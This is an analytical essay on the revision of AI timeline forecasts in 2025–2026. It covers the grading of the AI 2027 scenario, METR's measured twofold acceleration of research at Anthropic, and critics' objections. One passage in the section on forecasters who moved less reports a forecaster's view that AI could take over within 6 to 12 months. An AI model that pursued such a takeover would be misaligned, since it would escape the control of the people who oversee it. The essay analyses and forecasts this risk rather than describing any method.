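The group's revisions are easy to misread because they concern different milestones and different people. Until August 2026 the main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The table shows medians for Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, and a dash means there is no separate figure.

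| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | 2027 | likely in 2027 |

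Newspapers reported that the December revision moved the forecast for autonomous programming to the early 2030s and the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The first date fits Lifland's median but not Kokotajlo's, which was still in the 2020s. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for moving their dates earlier again in April. METR had updated its time-horizon tests, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. It would now need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, with 80% reliability. With a doubling time of four months, that change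 alone makes the date about six months earlier, although it reflects a judgement about the capability required, not a measurement of progress.

By August the forecasters were less satisfied with time horizons, since nobody knows which length of task corresponds to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

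That date depends heavily on the starting value, which is very hard to measure. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in a study that might stop them using it. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

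The three methods nevertheless produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They also changed their model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast take-offs less likely in its forecasts. Ord's argument about generation time supports the same conclusion.

Their ranges remained very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

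### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They combined the scores by category and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, a preliminary estimate in July was about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

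In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two. Its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

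The overall grade depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse indicators. The grade for METR's time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the forecasters' first published graph, which contained an error. It was 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the model they had meant to use.

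Most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. For example, coding agents became much more useful in 2025, while agents meant as personal assistants struggled to attract users. These successes are evidence that the authors understood the industry well, but they concern products that were already in development and don't test the forecast that research would speed up 2,000-fold within a year.

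At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. Their calculation stretches the whole take-off by a constant factor. This would be right only if the strength of the later feedback differed from the scenario by the same proportion as progress in 2025 did.

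### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something was likely to stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and examined staff numbers, use of computing power, and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

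The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

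Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

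Most of this help came from people using AI as an assistant. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it might soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

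The result depended on data that outsiders had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. The company's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

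### What could be wrong with the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate the returns parameter *r* for a real company. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

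METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which is some reason to trust METR's independence. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But both organisations used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

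The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the choice of baseline. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the data. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If a company improved by 14 points a year but the index recorded 10, a later rate of 19 would look like a 1.9-fold acceleration instead of a 1.4-fold one. The other explanation is that competitors adapt their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does.

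Acceleration also has causes other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to models that reason step by step. People can invent a better kind of model without much help from AI, and measured progress will still accelerate.

The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such tasks automatically. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that were already public. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people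 at scoring philosophical arguments. Good research depends on this kind of judgement, so progress on the index could double without the ability to lead research improving as quickly.

The highest estimates came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which were also the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount.

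People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, though people may still misjudge how much time they save.

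Some possible errors would make METR's estimate too low. A few growth rates rose further in the most recent data, and the index sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice. Progress could also accelerate further as companies automate more of their research. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore fairly reflects the evidence, but its two ends describe very different situations.

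### Why one study moved the forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. METR measured progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives the same figure of 1.7. They judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The figure is not directly comparable with the scenario's multipliers, which cover only software, because METR measured total progress, part of which comes from larger computers. If computing power contributes half of normal progress and its contribution does not change, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast.

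In August, the model's probability of an AI speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its members give a 35–65% chance that AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all mental work will arrive before 2028. They describe METR's report as the largest single reason for the change.

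They used several methods to get a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
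| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also implies 2027, but only if AI software can speed up its own progress without more computing power. Eth and Davidson had put the chance of this at 30–60% once AI does all the research.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use information from Anthropic, and two of them start from staff surveys or can be adjusted to fit them. The first method shows most clearly how one number can change a forecast. The model simulates many possible futures, and in Kokotajlo's August version at least 96 of every 100 had a smaller speed-up by November. If the forecasters discard those, only the few in which nearly everything went quickly remain. In a typical remaining simulation,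 AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's finding ten days later that AI had designed no useful evaluations fits badly with this, although METR tested public models, not Anthropic's internal ones.

When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The date of full automation depends on how fast AI's ability is growing, which is easier to estimate from two measurements than from the November speed-up alone, since that depends on how much AI could do by then.

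Discarding every simulation that does not match also treats the 1.7 as certain. How much the result should change our opinion depends on how often a study like METR's would find such a large speed-up when there was none. In an illustrative case, a large speed-up has a 4% chance before the study, and the study would detect a real one 80% of the time. If it would also wrongly report one in 2% of the other cases, the chance rises to about 63%. If it would wrongly report one in 20% of them, the chance rises only to 14%. Outsiders cannot tell which error rate is closer to the truth, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would help them.

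A real acceleration of 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, would mean an AI speed-up of only about 1.24 if AI's share of it is still 80%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's lower figure would therefore match what at least one well-informed forecaster already expected, while its central figure implies that an explosion might be a year away.

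Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, since a forecaster who never did so would be ignoring evidence. If forecasters can tell in advance that their next revision will be towards an earlier date, they should already have made it. Good forecasts therefore move in both directions, as these have done since 2025. A single outcome that had a 4% probability under a model does not discredit the model, because someone who follows ten unrelated indicators has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one surprise that large.

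But Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in less than three months. The new date was within his earlier range, so he had not been overconfident, but that range covered more than four decades for a less demanding milestone and told readers very little about when to act. The best explanation for the swings is that the forecasters sensibly responded to evidence, and that the date depends so strongly on a few poorly measured numbers that any new measurement can move it by years.

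The group's own attempt to explain the error supports this. The group tried several changes to the model's parameters and structure to see why the August forecast had been too slow, but reached no firm conclusion. A forecaster who does not know why a model failed has little reason to trust the corrected version much more. The forecast for 2027 can be tested soon, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September 2026.

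### Forecasters who moved less

Many others moved to earlier dates in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who had long defended slow take-off, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had argued earlier in 2026 that AI's help was "probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress" (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In November he extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

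Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so earlier. He may be right, but it was reasonable to trust an outside organisation more than companies that profit when investors expect rapid progress.

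Greenblatt had said in advance what would change his mind. In April 2026 he examined Anthropic's suggestion that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought this very unlikely but would expect an explosion much sooner if he came to believe it. A statement like this makes later revisions easier to judge, because readers can check whether the evidence the forecaster named has appeared.

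The most detailed criticism came from Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training models but not in the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold even if AI gave no extra help. Tadepalli therefore expects that experiments contributed about as much to the acceleration as AI did.

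He also thinks the reported productivity gains are impossible to believe. In his first analysis, he explained METR's result with a sevenfold speed-up in researchers' work. In the same model, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI systems, and he doubts that anyone at Anthropic would make that choice. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, rather than go back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress.

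OpenAI's question compares two AI models, so it leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. METR also measured acceleration relative to a period in which researchers were using AI, which makes this omission less of a problem. The larger problem is that OpenAI's staff may have benefited less from their models than Anthropic's staff did from theirs. Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24 and about 1.11, gives roughly 1.4. This is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9 but equal to the figure METR got with models from all developers, so his account is plausible if Anthropic's baseline was too low.

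Tadepalli also cites Google's recovery. Its latest models caught up on many public tests in November, although its research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI help were now the main source of progress, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that Google's unreleased models may still be weaker, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

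His remaining objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project treats AI that beats experts at everything as the next step after AI that beats them at AI research. Sceptics expect a delay between the two, because AI would need data from fields where testing is slow or results are hard to score. METR did not study that step, so its report is not evidence about whether the delay will occur. Tadepalli's objection does not affect the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it counts against bringing the date of general superintelligence forward by the same amount. Naam also disagrees with the project about the earlier step, because he thought the present feedback loop was several times too weak.

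### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, a year before METR's report, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers about the same feedback loop. The researchers came from companies and universities, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Interviews let people explain their reasons, which a survey with fixed answers does not. The sample was small and not randomly selected, so the number of interviewees who held a view cannot show how common it is in the field.

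Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI first to get better at programming and mathematics and gradually change from an assistant into a developer that works on its own. They disagreed about what would follow and when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

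Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may have known something that academics did not. They also chose to work at companies that expect AI to transform the world, and many own shares in their employers. METR's report supports the idea that they had better information to some extent, since the acceleration was clearest in data from inside Anthropic. It cannot settle the disagreement, because the academics mainly doubted that growth would become explosive, and a doubling of pace is compatible with their view.

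The participants also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. By October 2026 Anthropic was using several such models in its research, and the public learned how much they had changed the company's pace of progress only because it had given METR access.
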